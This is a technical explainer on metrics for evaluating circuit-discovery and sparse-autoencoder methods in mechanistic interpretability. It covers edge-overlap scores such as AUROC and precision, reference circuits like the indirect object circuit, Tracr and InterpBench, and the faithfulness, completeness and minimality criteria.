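# Metrics for scoring recovered circuits and features against known structure

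## What is scored, and where the known structure comes from

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to use a trained neural network's weights and activations to work out what the network computes. Some of their results are claims that a circuit, meaning a small set of the network's components, does a certain job, such as supplying the right name at the end of a sentence. Others are claims about features, which are directions in the space of the network's internal activations that are each supposed to stand for a concept. Either kind of claim can look convincing and be wrong, and for a large language model there is no known correct answer to check it against. Researchers therefore test their methods where a correct answer or an acceptable substitute is available, and compute a score. The scores disagree fairly often, partly because of the reference answers used to compute them.

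### The network as a graph

Most work on circuits concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector, called the residual stream, for each token position. Attention heads move information from one position to another. MLP blocks, which are small feed-forward networks, transform the vector at a single position. Every component reads from the stream through one matrix and adds its output back through another. Because components only add to the stream, the vector that a late component reads is the sum of the token's embedding and the earlier components' outputs.

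That sum is what lets researchers draw the network as a computation graph. The components are the nodes, and an edge runs from each component to every later one that could read its output, including those many layers further on. Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026), in *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, give the algebra: if component $i$ writes through $W_O^i$ and component $j$ reads through $W_I^j$, the product $W_I^j W_O^i$ describes what $j$ can pick up from $i$. (Most transformers also rescale the stream before each read. Researchers count the rescaling as part of the reading node, which keeps the graph exact, though the edge is then no longer a fixed matrix.)

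An attention head has separate inputs for its queries, keys and values. The match between its query and its keys sets how strongly it draws on each position, and the value is the content it copies from there. A graph can therefore replace a single edge into a head with three. A finer graph can also have a separate node for each token position or each neuron.

A circuit is a subgraph of this graph, and its relative size depends on the units counted. GPT-2 small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, has 144 attention heads, and its best-known circuit includes 26 of them, or 18%. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien et al., 2022), which reported that circuit, counts pairs of head and token position and gets 1.1%. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker et al., 2023) represents it as 1,041 of the 32,923 edges in a graph, or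 about 3%.

### Patching, on one prompt

Given the clean input "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The corrupted input is the same sentence with the names changed so that no answer stands out: "When Alice and Bob went to the store, Charlie gave a drink to".

To patch a node, we first run the network on the corrupted prompt and store its activations. We then run it on the clean prompt, replace that node's activation with the stored one, and let everything downstream recompute. If the preference for "Mary" collapses, the node was carrying something the task needs. We can also patch a single edge, so that only one downstream component gets the corrupted contribution and the others keep the clean one. To run a circuit on its own, we patch everything outside it at once.

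Replacing an activation so that it no longer carries its information is called ablation, and there are several choices of replacement:

- Zero ablation puts in zeros. Zero is an arbitrary value, though, and later components may rely on a node's average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found the results noisy.
- Mean ablation puts in the node's average over some set of prompts, which removes what varies across the set and keeps what is constant. Wang and colleagues averaged over three-name prompts like the Alice one. An average over the original prompts would have preserved a useful fact, namely that one of the names occurs twice.
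- Resample ablation puts in the node's value on another input, as in the example above. Its advocates argue that zeros and means push the network into states it would never reach by itself.

Which of these one picks can change what counts as the circuit, a problem that has a later section to itself.

### Two ways to measure the output

A network gives each candidate token a raw score, called a logit, and converts the logits into probabilities. The logit difference is the logit of the right answer minus that of a chosen wrong one, here "Mary" minus "John". Because probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of logits, this difference equals the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities. Over 100,000 prompts of this type, Wang and colleagues measured an average difference of 3.56 for GPT-2 small, which corresponds to the right name being about 35 times as likely as the wrong one.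 The measure ignores all other tokens, and the right name's average probability was only 49%.

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares whole distributions. With $P$ for the full network's next-token probabilities and $Q$ for those of the patched network,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_t P(t)\log\frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

where the sum runs over all tokens $t$. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise, and it needs no list of right and wrong answers.

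Logit difference and KL divergence can disagree. A subgraph may prefer "Mary" more strongly than the whole network does, for instance because it lacks a part that works against the right answer. Conmy and colleagues saw logit differences from 1.5 to 5.0 during one automated search. A subgraph at 5.0 scores better than GPT-2 small on logit difference, but KL divergence counts its stronger preference as a departure from the full network. Conmy and colleagues came to prefer KL divergence for that reason, though it also registers changes in tokens that have nothing to do with the task.

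### The indirect object task and its heads

The prompt about Mary and John is an example of a task called indirect object identification (IOI). Two names appear, one of them appears again as the giver, and the correct continuation is the other name. A simple procedure solves the task by listing the names, removing any that occurs twice, and outputting the remaining name. Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the logits, patching one path after another, and sorted the heads they found into seven classes.

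Duplicate-token heads at the second "John" attend to the first "John" and write its position into the stream. Induction heads at the second "John" supply the same information indirectly. They attend to "went", the word after the first "John", where previous-token heads have already copied a trace of that "John". Four S-inhibition heads (S for the subject, John) then move this information to the end of the prompt and write it into the queries of three name-mover heads, which reduces those heads' attention to both occurrences of "John". The name movers therefore attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output.

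Two classes of heads fit the procedure less well and complicate nearly every metric. The two negative name movers lower the score of whatever name they attend to, including the right answer. Wang and colleagues guess that this hedging limits the loss from confident mistakes. Eight backup name movers mostly take up the copying job only when someone ablates the regular name movers.

### Circuits found by hand

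The IOI circuit and a few others like it have since been used to score automated methods, though the IOI circuit was not really made for that. Wang and colleagues studied attention heads but not the MLP blocks. Removing any one MLP after the first did little harm, but removing all of them left the network unable to do the task. The MLPs therefore matter, and the published circuit does not account for them. Wang and colleagues also could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

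Turning such a circuit into a list of edges requires further decisions. For IOI, Conmy and colleagues joined every head in one class to every head in the class it feeds, and added connections to the MLPs. For the task of completing "The war lasted from 1517 to 15" with a later year, the published GPT-2 small circuit included so many early connections into certain queries that they would have made up more than half of its edges. Conmy and colleagues kept only the ones from MLPs, which they call a compromise. A third reference, for completing Python documentation, listed eight heads. Two of them were irrelevant on the task's own prompts, and the automated search found a head outside the eight that the original analysts had also added later. Scoring against a reference that includes irrelevant heads and omits relevant ones will count some correct results as errors.

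Conmy and colleagues say that their ground truth "is not 100% reliable". *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites evidence that many published circuits fail strict tests of sufficiency and necessity. Tan and colleagues know of no established way to get a unique or provably correct circuit for a real-world transformer. Hand-found circuits do have one advantage over the alternatives, because they describe networks that nobody built for testing.

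### Programs compiled into weights

Building a transformer from a known program avoids having to guess its structure. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár et al., 2023) presents a compiler that turns a readable program into transformer weights. The programs are written in RASP, a small language whose operations mirror a transformer's parts. Elementwise operations on a sequence correspond to MLP blocks, and operations that select positions and average over them correspond to attention heads.

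Tracr traces the program into a graph of operations and works out which values each variable can take. It translates each operation separately into an MLP or attention block, using a library of hand-engineered blocks, and assigns the blocks to layers so that each comes after the blocks it depends on. Then it gives every variable its own orthogonal subspace of the residual stream and writes out the weight matrices. A standard example computes, at each position, the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". For the input a, x, b, x, the output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. In the compiled network, an MLP writes a variable that is 1 at every "x" and 0 elsewhere, and one attention head averages that variable over the positions so far. Conmy and colleagues' version of the circuit has ten edges, all known from the construction.

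No training run would produce such a network, because most of its weights are zero and no two variables share a direction. Lindner and colleagues tried to make their models more realistic by using gradient descent to compress the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting program kept nearly perfect accuracy, but its layer outputs had a cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It had switched to a different encoding of each token's target position. The compressed network was more natural, but the program no longer described it exactly. Lindner and colleagues advise treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, which seems right, since a method should at least be able to recover ten known edges, but doing so doesn't show much.

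### Networks trained to have a given circuit

A middle way is to train an ordinary network by gradient descent while forcing it to follow a chosen algorithm. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks*, call their technique interchange intervention training. One first assigns each variable $V$ of the algorithm to a set of neurons $\Pi(V)$. One then draws a base input $b$ and a source input $s$, runs the algorithm on $b$ with $V$ set to the value it would have on $s$, does the same to the neurons in the network, and trains the network to give the algorithm's answer:

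$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(\mathrm{IntInv}(\text{algorithm},b,s,V),\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\text{network},b,s,\Pi(V))\big).$$

Here IntInv stands for the output after the swap, which is the same operation as resample ablation.

An example from Geiger and colleagues shows why correct outputs are not enough to establish that a network implements an algorithm. A network computes "p and q" with two hidden units, $0.45p+0.05q$ and $0.05p+0.5q$, and answers true when their sum exceeds 1. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose we run it on the base input (false, true), but replace the first unit's value with its value from the source input (true, false). The algorithm now has p and q both true, so it answers true, but the network gets 0.45 + 0.5 = 0.95 and answers false. Of the 32 possible swaps, 6 go wrong in this way, and a single training update fixes them all.

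The technique has a gap, which Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024), in *INTERPBENCH*, identified. Training never touches the neurons that have no counterpart in the algorithm, so those neurons can go on influencing the output. The assigned parts then behave correctly under every swap, and the supposed circuit is still not the whole story. Strict interchange intervention training adds a second loss,

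$$\sum_{b,s}\mathrm{Loss}\big(y_b,\ \mathrm{IntInv}(\text{network},b,s,V^{\text{out}})\big),$$

where $V^{\text{out}}$ is a part outside the circuit and $y_b$ is the correct answer for the base. Swapping an outside part should change nothing, and the network pays a penalty whenever it does.

InterpBench is a collection of 86 small transformers that Gupta and colleagues made this way. For 85 of them, the algorithm is a Tracr-compiled program. Each of these new networks has up to four heads per layer, where the compiled one usually has one or two, so some heads can lie outside the circuit. They assigned the program's heads to randomly chosen heads in the same layer. The remaining network follows a simplified IOI circuit, with each step of the algorithm assigned to an entire layer. Gupta and colleagues compared circuit-finding methods on the 16 main models, which they trained until both kinds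 of swap always gave the required output on held-out data.

When Gupta and colleagues resampled individual nodes in these models, parts outside the circuit had almost no effect, whereas plain interchange training left several with large effects. The weights also look much more like those of a normally trained network than Tracr's do. However, parts outside the circuit do affect the output under zero ablation. This may be harmless, because the strictness loss permits an outside part to contribute a constant, which resampling preserves and zeroing removes. But Gupta and colleagues concede that it may also mean the circuits are "not entirely true".

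The models are tiny, and each does one job. The same training also does not reliably extend the collection. Tan and colleagues applied it to 30 further programs, and only 8 passed their check. Still, the collection is probably the best ground truth available for scoring edges.

### Activations made from chosen directions

Features need a different sort of answer key. The usual tool for finding them is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a network trained to rewrite an activation vector $a$ as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary:

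$$f=\sigma\big(W_{\text{enc}}(a-b_{\text{dec}})+b_{\text{enc}}\big),\qquad \hat a=W_{\text{dec}}f+b_{\text{dec}}.$$

The entries of $f$, called latents, measure how much of each direction is present. Training pushes the reconstruction $\hat a$ towards $a$ while keeping most latents at zero. Ideally, the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ end up as the directions in which the model stores its concepts. Researchers think there are many more of these directions than the space has dimensions, so the directions have to overlap, which is called superposition.

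The true features of a language model are unknown, so researchers generate synthetic activations from directions they choose, $a=\sum_i c_i d_i+b$, where each $d_i$ is a true feature, most of the coefficients $c_i$ are zero on any sample, and $b$ is a fixed offset. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, use 16,384 directions in 768 dimensions, with about 34 active at a time. They add structure that real concepts plausibly have. Some features tend to occur together, and some can be active only when a more general one is, as "golden retriever" requires "dog". The recommended autoencoder has only 4,096 latents, because autoencoders for real models are presumably also too narrow. It can therefore match at most a quarter of the true features one to one. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses 3,200 directions in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active, and a dictionary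 with exactly as many latents as true features. Recovering half the features would mean quite different things in these two setups, and *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) warns that such comparisons establish recovery only "for the chosen generator".

The directions and coefficients here are known exactly, but real activations may not be sums of this kind. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore call their benchmark a lower-bound test, because an autoencoder that fails when the assumption holds by construction is unlikely to succeed on real activations, where it may not hold. These synthetic vectors also don't feed into a network, so one can compare directions and activity but cannot test what a feature does.

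### Two questions

Conmy and colleagues judge a circuit-finding method by whether it identifies the subgraph that carries out the algorithm and whether it leaves out the parts that play no role. Neither criterion is useful alone, because a method can perfectly satisfy the first by returning the entire network and the second by returning nothing.

Each family of scores answers these questions with different measurements. Given a list of reference edges, an evaluator counts how many of them the method found and how many other edges it included. Without such a list, the evaluator can run the circuit alone to measure how well it does the task, then check whether any of its parts are unnecessary. If the algorithm is known, swapping a part assigned to it should change the output as the algorithm specifies, and swapping any other part should not change the output. For features, the evaluator checks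 whether each true direction has a close match in the dictionary, and counts the dictionary entries that match nothing or duplicate one another.

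## Scoring a circuit by its overlap with reference edges

If a method finds mechanisms, it should return the right parts when we run it on a network whose mechanism we already know. This is the argument for scoring a circuit by its parts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) starts from the same intuition, that high overlap with a known circuit means the method found the correct one, and then looks for a better measure.

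Another argument for scoring by overlap is that a method can improve a behavioural score without finding a real circuit. Conmy and colleagues scrambled the weights of a small trained network, which should leave no circuit for the task, and ran three search methods on the result. Two of the three could still find subgraphs that improved the behavioural score. Scoring against a reference circuit avoids this problem because a method gets credit only for edges in the reference.

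Gupta and colleagues treat their small models with trained-in circuits as a minimum test, much as Lindner and colleagues treat compiled models. In *Automatic Circuit Discovery*, a set of seminar notes, Atkinson and Prakash (2024) were unimpressed by the first algorithm that researchers checked against known circuits. They thought the idea of checking algorithms this way was the more valuable contribution and had "held up reasonably well".

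### Counting edges

Once there is a reference, circuit discovery becomes binary classification. Every edge in the computation graph is either in the reference circuit or outside it, and the method either includes the edge or leaves it out. Write $E$ for the set of all edges, $R$ for the reference and $C$ for the recovered circuit. Then

$$\text{TPR}=\frac{|C\cap R|}{|R|},\qquad \text{FPR}=\frac{|C\setminus R|}{|E\setminus R|},\qquad \text{precision}=\frac{|C\cap R|}{|C|}.$$

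The true-positive rate (TPR), also called recall, is the share of reference edges that the method found. The false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of all other edges that it wrongly included. Precision is the share of the recovered edges that belong to the reference. TPR and FPR measure Conmy and colleagues' two criteria for a circuit-finding method.

Two further scores combine both kinds of error in one number:

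$$F_1=\frac{2\,|C\cap R|}{|C|+|R|},\qquad J=\frac{|C\cap R|}{|C\cup R|}.$$

$F_1$ is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and $J$ is the Jaccard overlap. Suppose a method returns 12 edges for the compiled program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens, and 8 of them are among the ten reference edges. Recall is 0.80, precision 0.67, $F_1$ 0.73 and Jaccard 0.57. Jaccard is lower than $F_1$ unless both are 0 or 1, but since $J=F_1/(2-F_1)$, both scores rank any set of circuits for one task in the same order.

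### How the methods choose edges

*BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* (2025) divides circuit discovery into two stages, scoring the edges and then selecting some of them. This division fits gradient-based methods well, but older search methods separate the stages less clearly, which affects how one can draw a curve for them.

Automatic Circuit DisCovery (ACDC), which Conmy and colleagues introduced, removes edges one at a time. It begins with the whole graph $G$ and works backwards from the output. At each node it goes through the incoming edges, replaces one edge's contribution with the corrupted value, and measures how far the pruned network's predictions have moved from the full network's. If $H$ is the graph that remains at that point, the edge $e$ goes for good when

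$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H\setminus e)-D_{\mathrm{KL}}(G\,\|\,H)<\tau.$$

Running the search at one threshold $\tau$ yields one circuit, without ranking its edges. Repeating the search at other thresholds gives a family of circuits. These need not be nested, since each decision to remove or keep an edge depends on what the search has already removed. On the indirect object task, a run at $\tau=0.0575$ kept nine attention heads, all of them among the 26 in the published circuit. A run at $\tau=0.00398$ kept 443 edges. Its circuit included negative name movers, which the first run had missed, but also several heads that the published circuit does not list.

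ACDC runs the network once (a forward pass) for every edge it considers. Conmy and colleagues' nine-head run took 8 minutes on a data-centre GPU, but runs that kept more than a tenth of the edges sometimes took hours.

Subnetwork probing trains a mask that assigns each component a number between 0 and 1, which blends its clean activation (at 1) with its corrupted one (at 0). Gradient descent adjusts the numbers jointly to keep the KL divergence low, while a penalty with weight $\lambda$ pushes them towards 0. Rounding each number to 0 or 1 after training gives the circuit. A larger $\lambda$ gives a smaller circuit, so varying $\lambda$ produces the family of circuits. The original version masks nodes, so Conmy and colleagues counted an edge as recovered when both its ends survived. A later section discusses the problems with this conversion. A newer version masks edges directly.

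Head importance scoring, originally a way of shrinking networks, does give a ranking. For a component $C$ with clean input $x_i$, corrupted input $x_i'$ and task metric $F$, Conmy and colleagues' adaptation computes

$$I_C=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\big(C(x_i)-C(x_i')\big)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial F(x_i)}{\partial C(x_i)}\right|.$$

The gradient measures how sensitive the metric is to a small change in the component's output, and the difference is the change that patching would make to that output. Their product estimates the effect of patching without doing it. Keeping the $k$ highest-scoring components, for every $k$, gives a nested family of circuits.

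Edge attribution patching (EAP), from Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, applies the same estimate to edges. If $L$ is the task metric and an edge carries $e_{\text{clean}}$ on the clean prompt and $e_{\text{corr}}$ on the corrupted one, its score is the first-order term of a Taylor expansion,

$$\Delta_e L=(e_{\text{corr}}-e_{\text{clean}})^{\top}\frac{\partial L}{\partial e_{\text{clean}}}.$$

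Syed and colleagues average this over prompt pairs, take the absolute value, and keep the top $k$ edges. Computing all the scores takes two forward passes and one backward pass (the computation that produces gradients). One backward pass is enough because a node's input is the sum of the contributions from its incoming edges. The gradient with respect to each of those edges therefore equals the gradient with respect to the node's input, which the backward pass computes.

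EAP can't use the KL divergence as its metric. On the clean prompt, the divergence between the network and itself is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and every edge would score zero. Syed and colleagues instead use task metrics such as logit difference. Edges from the negative name movers get scores of the opposite sign to those from the ordinary name movers, so ranking edges by absolute score keeps both kinds near the top. ACDC missed the negative name movers at every threshold when run on logit difference.

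A gradient at a single point can mislead when the metric curves between the clean and corrupted values. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* introduced EAP with integrated gradients (EAP-IG), which averages gradients at several points along a path between those values.

Methods that score edges still need a rule for selecting which ones to keep. Taking the top $k$ edges can include some that have no path to the output. A greedy search guarantees a valid circuit but makes each choice locally. The *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task* paper therefore treats selection as an integer linear program, which optimises over all edges at once under a fixed budget.

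### From a family of circuits to one number

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the TPR of each circuit in a family against its FPR and joins the points. The empty circuit is at (0, 0) and the full graph is at (1, 1). The area under the curve is the AUROC. When a method ranks every edge, the AUROC equals the probability that a randomly chosen reference edge ranks above a randomly chosen edge from outside the reference. It is about 0.5 for a random ranking and 1 for a perfect one.

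ACDC and subnetwork probing produce scattered points instead of a ranking, so drawing a curve requires a rule for joining them. Conmy and colleagues first drop every circuit that another circuit beats on both rates, which leaves the Pareto frontier. They then join the remaining points with a curve that stays flat at one circuit's TPR until it reaches the next circuit's FPR, then jumps up. This is pessimistic because the method gets no credit for intermediate circuits it never returned.

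The choice of segments can change the area considerably. If a method returns a single circuit with a TPR of 0.90 and an FPR of 0.05, pessimistic segments give an area of 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855, while straight lines through the same point give 0.925. A method that returned only the empty circuit and the full graph would score 0 with pessimistic segments and 0.5 with a straight line, so 0.5 is not really the chance level when a method returns only a few circuits.

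To compute average precision, one goes down the ranking and weights the precision at each step by the recall gained there:

$$\text{AP}=\sum_k(\text{recall}_k-\text{recall}_{k-1})\,\text{precision}_k.$$

It summarises the precision–recall curve much as AUROC summarises the ROC curve, though the two can give quite different impressions of the same ranking.

### Tests on hand-found and compiled circuits

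Conmy and colleagues compared ACDC, subnetwork probing and head importance scoring on five tasks. Three have reference circuits found by hand: the indirect object task, the later-year task ("Greater-Than") and completing Python documentation ("Docstring"), which uses a four-layer attention-only model. The other two are compiled programs. The edge AUROCs below come from runs with corrupted activations. The methods used KL divergence on the language tasks and a distance similar to squared error on the compiled ones, whose outputs are not probability distributions.

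| Task | Reference edges | ACDC | Subnetwork probing | Head importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object | 1,041 | 0.869 | 0.823 | 0.789 |
| Greater-Than | 262 | 0.853 | 0.806 | 0.693 |
| Docstring | 37 | 0.982 | 0.937 | 0.805 |
| Fraction of "x" (compiled) | 10 | 0.679 | 0.525 | 0.679 |
| List reversal (compiled) | 15 | 0.200 | 0.193 | 0.577 |

On the language tasks, ACDC scores a little under 0.05 higher than subnetwork probing each time, and head importance scores lower than both. But ACDC scores only 0.200 on one of the compiled tasks, which are the only ones where the reference is beyond doubt. Pessimistic segments can pull a method's score well below 0.5 if it produces few useful circuits, so this result need not mean that ACDC ranks the edges backwards. With zero ablation, ACDC recovers both compiled circuits perfectly. Conmy and colleagues decline to name a generally best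 method because the results vary so much with the task and the settings.

Syed and colleagues then compared EAP with ACDC on the three language tasks. EAP had the largest area on two tasks and on average, while ACDC with KL divergence had the largest on the third. On the indirect object task, only six of the edges with the most extreme scores (beyond ±0.25) lay outside the reference.

EAP only approximates patching, so it is odd that it beats a method that actually patches. Syed and colleagues checked whether the approximation is simply very accurate by comparing EAP's scores with the measured effects of patching the same edges on the Docstring task. The correlation was weak ($R^2=0.27$), and EAP tended to overestimate the effects by a factor of about two. The worst cases they examined involved edges leaving the embeddings. EAP's high AUROC therefore does not come from accurate estimates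 of each edge's effect. AUROC depends only on the order of the edges, so a method can get the effect sizes badly wrong and still rank most reference edges near the top.

On Docstring, running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining graph improved on EAP alone, including by Youden's $J$ statistic, the largest value of TPR minus FPR across the thresholds. Since EAP takes very little compute, using it to remove most of the graph before a slow search seems sensible, although the evidence comes from one task on one small model.

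### Tests on trained-in circuits

Three hand-found circuits, with some errors in them, are too few to distinguish methods whose scores differ by 0.05. Gupta and colleagues ran five methods (ACDC, subnetwork probing on nodes, subnetwork probing on edges, EAP, and EAP-IG with ten points on the path) on InterpBench's 16 main models. They computed an edge AUROC for each method on each model and tested the differences between methods.

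Alongside the significance tests they report an effect size, $\hat A_{12}$, which is the probability that a randomly drawn score from one method exceeds a randomly drawn score from the other, with 0.5 meaning no difference. Here are ACDC's comparisons with the other four:

| ACDC against | $p$-value | $\hat A_{12}$ |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
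| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC clearly beats plain EAP and node-level probing, but it is not statistically distinguishable from EAP-IG. Gupta and colleagues also call its advantage over edge-level probing significant, but the effect size is below their threshold for a small effect and smaller than for EAP-IG, where they call the difference insignificant. They name their test as Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney, which treats the two sets of scores as unrelated samples. With 16 scores a side, an $\hat A_{12}$ of 0.54 would give a $p$-value near 0.7 on that test. The published $p$-values look more like those of the paired Wilcoxon test, which compares the methods model by model. If so, ACDC beats edge-level probing fairly consistently but by small margins, and I would not put much weight on the difference. EAP-IG and edge-level probing are also statistically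 indistinguishable ($p=0.31$), so they share the top with ACDC.

Plain EAP's low score contrasts with Syed and colleagues' result. Gupta and colleagues found that the gradients in these models were very small, possibly because they had trained the models until every swap gave the required output. Small gradients would hurt methods that rely on gradients at a single point, but not ACDC, which patches each edge. EAP's low score may therefore be due as much to how Gupta and colleagues trained the models as to EAP itself. On one model, which checks whether each token's length is odd or even, every method except EAP beat ACDC.

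Tan and colleagues have since applied two more methods to an enlarged InterpBench. The first, Graph Circuit Learning (GCL), trains one graph neural network, a network that passes information between connected parts of a graph, on 25 models with known circuits. The trained network then scores edges in models outside its training set, using inputs that include each edge's clean and corrupted activations and gradients. The second method adapts PGExplainer, a tool for explaining graph neural networks. It fits a small scoring network to each model separately and doesn't need a reference circuit.

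On 16 held-out models, GCL reached a median edge AUROC of 0.946 and PGExplainer 0.950. Both scored below EAP-IG, though the ranking depends on how one builds the ROC curve. When Tan and colleagues cut the connections GCL uses to pass information, its median fell to 0.926, so the graph structure contributes something. To keep the test fair, they looked for models that shared a program or a circuit. They dropped 48 of InterpBench's 86 models because their circuits duplicated those of eight others once each head's inputs are merged, so the benchmark is much less varied than its size suggests.

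### Why a high AUROC can hide a poor circuit

A method can have an AUROC near 0.95 and still return many false positives. Reference circuits are sparse, so most candidate edges lie outside them, and even a low false-positive rate can add many wrong edges.

Take the indirect object reference, with 1,041 of 32,923 edges. Suppose a method finds 90% of the reference edges at a false-positive rate of 5%. It has found about 937 correct edges. The graph contains 31,882 other edges, and 5% of those is about 1,594. The precision is

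$$\frac{937}{937+1594}\approx 0.37,$$

so nearly two thirds of the recovered circuit is wrong. Its $F_1$ is 0.52 and its Jaccard overlap 0.36. To reach 90% precision at the same recall, the method would have to bring its false-positive rate down to about 0.3%.

In general, if a fraction $\pi$ of all edges belongs to the reference,

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\pi\,\text{TPR}}{\pi\,\text{TPR}+(1-\pi)\,\text{FPR}}.$$

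If half the edges were in the reference, the same two rates would give a precision of 95%. With the Greater-Than reference, which has 262 edges in the same network, they give about 13%. The point on the ROC plot is the same in all three cases.

Tan and colleagues' results show the effect on real methods. The median reference circuit in their held-out models contains 5.7% of the edges. They measured average precision, as well as precision and recall when each method could return no more edges than the reference has.

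| Method | Mean average precision | Median precision at reference size or below | Median recall at reference size or below |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | 0.615 | 0.583 | 0.583 |
| ACDC | 0.581 | 0.708 | 0.562 |
| PGExplainer | 0.553 | 0.500 | 0.487 |
| Edge subnetwork probing | 0.509 | 0.500 | 0.473 |
| GCL | 0.489 | 0.534 | 0.462 |
| EAP | 0.487 | 0.600 | 0.586 |
| Node subnetwork probing | 0.352 | 0.500 | 0.362 |

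Under this limit, GCL finds less than half of the reference edges, while plain EAP finds nearly 59%, even though GCL has a slightly higher median AUROC (0.946). Cutting GCL's connections reduces its AUROC by only 0.02, but lowers its precision from 0.534 to 0.381 and its recall from 0.462 to 0.300.

Much of the area under an ROC curve comes from circuits with too many wrong edges to be worth studying. On the indirect object graph, a false-positive rate of 10% means about 3,200 wrong edges, three times the size of the reference, and nine tenths of the horizontal axis lies beyond that point. Precision and recall are a better summary when researchers plan to study the top-ranked edges as the circuit, which is the usual reason for running these methods. They are also better for comparing methods that all have AUROCs above 0.9. If the purpose is only to discard most of the graph before a slower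 search, as in Syed and colleagues' combination of EAP and ACDC, false positives do little harm and the ROC curve is a reasonable guide.

AUROC is easier to compare across tasks. A random ranking has an AUROC of about 0.5 whatever the size of the reference, but its average precision is roughly the base rate, which is 0.03 on the indirect object task and 0.008 on Greater-Than. An average precision of 0.4 is therefore a much larger improvement relative to chance on Greater-Than, and averaging across tasks hides this difference unless one also reports the base rates.

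## Scoring a circuit by what it does: faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Precision, recall and AUROC need a list of reference edges, which nobody has for most networks and tasks. Researchers can still test what a circuit does. A circuit is a claim that certain components carry out a task, so if we ablate everything else, the network should still do the task much as it did before. Checking this requires only the network, some prompts and a choice of ablation. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, scores circuits this way on four ordinary language models with up to 8 billion parameters. It uses edge overlap only for one small model trained to contain a known circuit.

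Researchers can also check a reference circuit by running it. If the published circuit for the indirect object identification (IOI) task behaves differently from GPT-2 small when it runs alone, a method that recovers a different circuit may be right.

A circuit can match the network's behaviour on the task and still leave out much of what the network does. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for their IOI circuit, and matching behaviour is only the first.

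### Three criteria

Let $M$ be the full network and $C$ a circuit, and let $F(C)$ be the average logit difference over the task's prompts when everything outside $C$ is ablated. Faithfulness compares the circuit with the network:

$$|F(M)-F(C)|.$$

A smaller gap means a more faithful circuit. For the IOI circuit, Wang and colleagues measured a gap of 0.46 against the full network's logit difference of 3.56, so the circuit alone reaches 87% of the network's score. Because the metric averages over prompts before subtracting, prompts where the circuit prefers the right name more strongly than the network does can cancel out prompts where it prefers it less strongly.

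A toy example shows why this criterion is not enough. Suppose a network contains two identical chains of components, $C_1$ and $C_2$, which share no parts. Each chain computes the answer, and the network combines their results with an OR. The score is 1 when the answer is right and 0 otherwise. Running $C_1$ alone gives 1, the same as the full network, so $C_1$ is perfectly faithful even though it is only half of the mechanism.

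Completeness is meant to catch this. For every subset $K$ of the circuit, we remove $K$ from both the circuit and the network and compare what is left:

$$|F(C\setminus K)-F(M\setminus K)|.$$

This incompleteness score should be small for every $K$. Setting $K=C_1$ shows that $C_1$ is incomplete. Removing $K$ from the circuit leaves nothing, which scores 0, while removing it from the network leaves $C_2$, which still scores 1. The difference is 1, the largest possible.

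The whole network would pass both criteria, so a third has to penalise unnecessary parts. Minimality requires that for every node $v$ in the circuit there is some set $K$ of other nodes in the circuit for which

$$|F(C\setminus(K\cup\{v\}))-F(C\setminus K)|$$

is large. In the toy network, the right answer is $C_1\cup C_2$. Removing a single node from it changes nothing, because the other chain still works. But if we first remove all of $C_2$, then removing any node of $C_1$ takes the score from 1 to 0. Setting aside $K$ first is what allows a redundant part to count as necessary.

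Completeness has to hold for every subset $K$, while minimality needs only one suitable $K$ per node. A search that misses some subsets can therefore make an incomplete circuit look complete or a necessary node look unnecessary.

### How the indirect object circuit did

A circuit with 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues sampled them in three ways. They drew ten subsets at random, took each class of heads in turn (all the name movers, for example), and ran a greedy search that built ten subsets head by head to make the incompleteness score as large as it could.

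The random subsets and the classes all gave small scores, which would suggest that the circuit is complete. But the greedy search found subsets with scores of up to 3.09, or 87% of the network's original logit difference. Most of these subsets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not interpret them.

To test minimality, they looked for a set $K$ of other heads, chosen separately for each head, whose removal would expose that head's effect. Removing the other heads of the same class was usually enough, but a few heads needed a more carefully chosen $K$. Removing each head then changed the logit difference by at least 1% of its original value, or about 0.04. That is a low threshold, given that the researchers chose each $K$ to make the head's effect large. The backup name movers, which mostly act when the regular name movers are gone, had the smallest effects.

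Wang and colleagues also scored a simpler, naive circuit, which has no backup or negative name movers and keeps only two of the induction heads and two of the duplicate-token heads. Its faithfulness gap is 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's 0.46, so faithfulness alone would favor it. Removing random subsets or whole classes of heads showed that it is incomplete, because the network did much better than the naive circuit after the same removals. However, the greedy search found similarly large incompleteness scores for both circuits.

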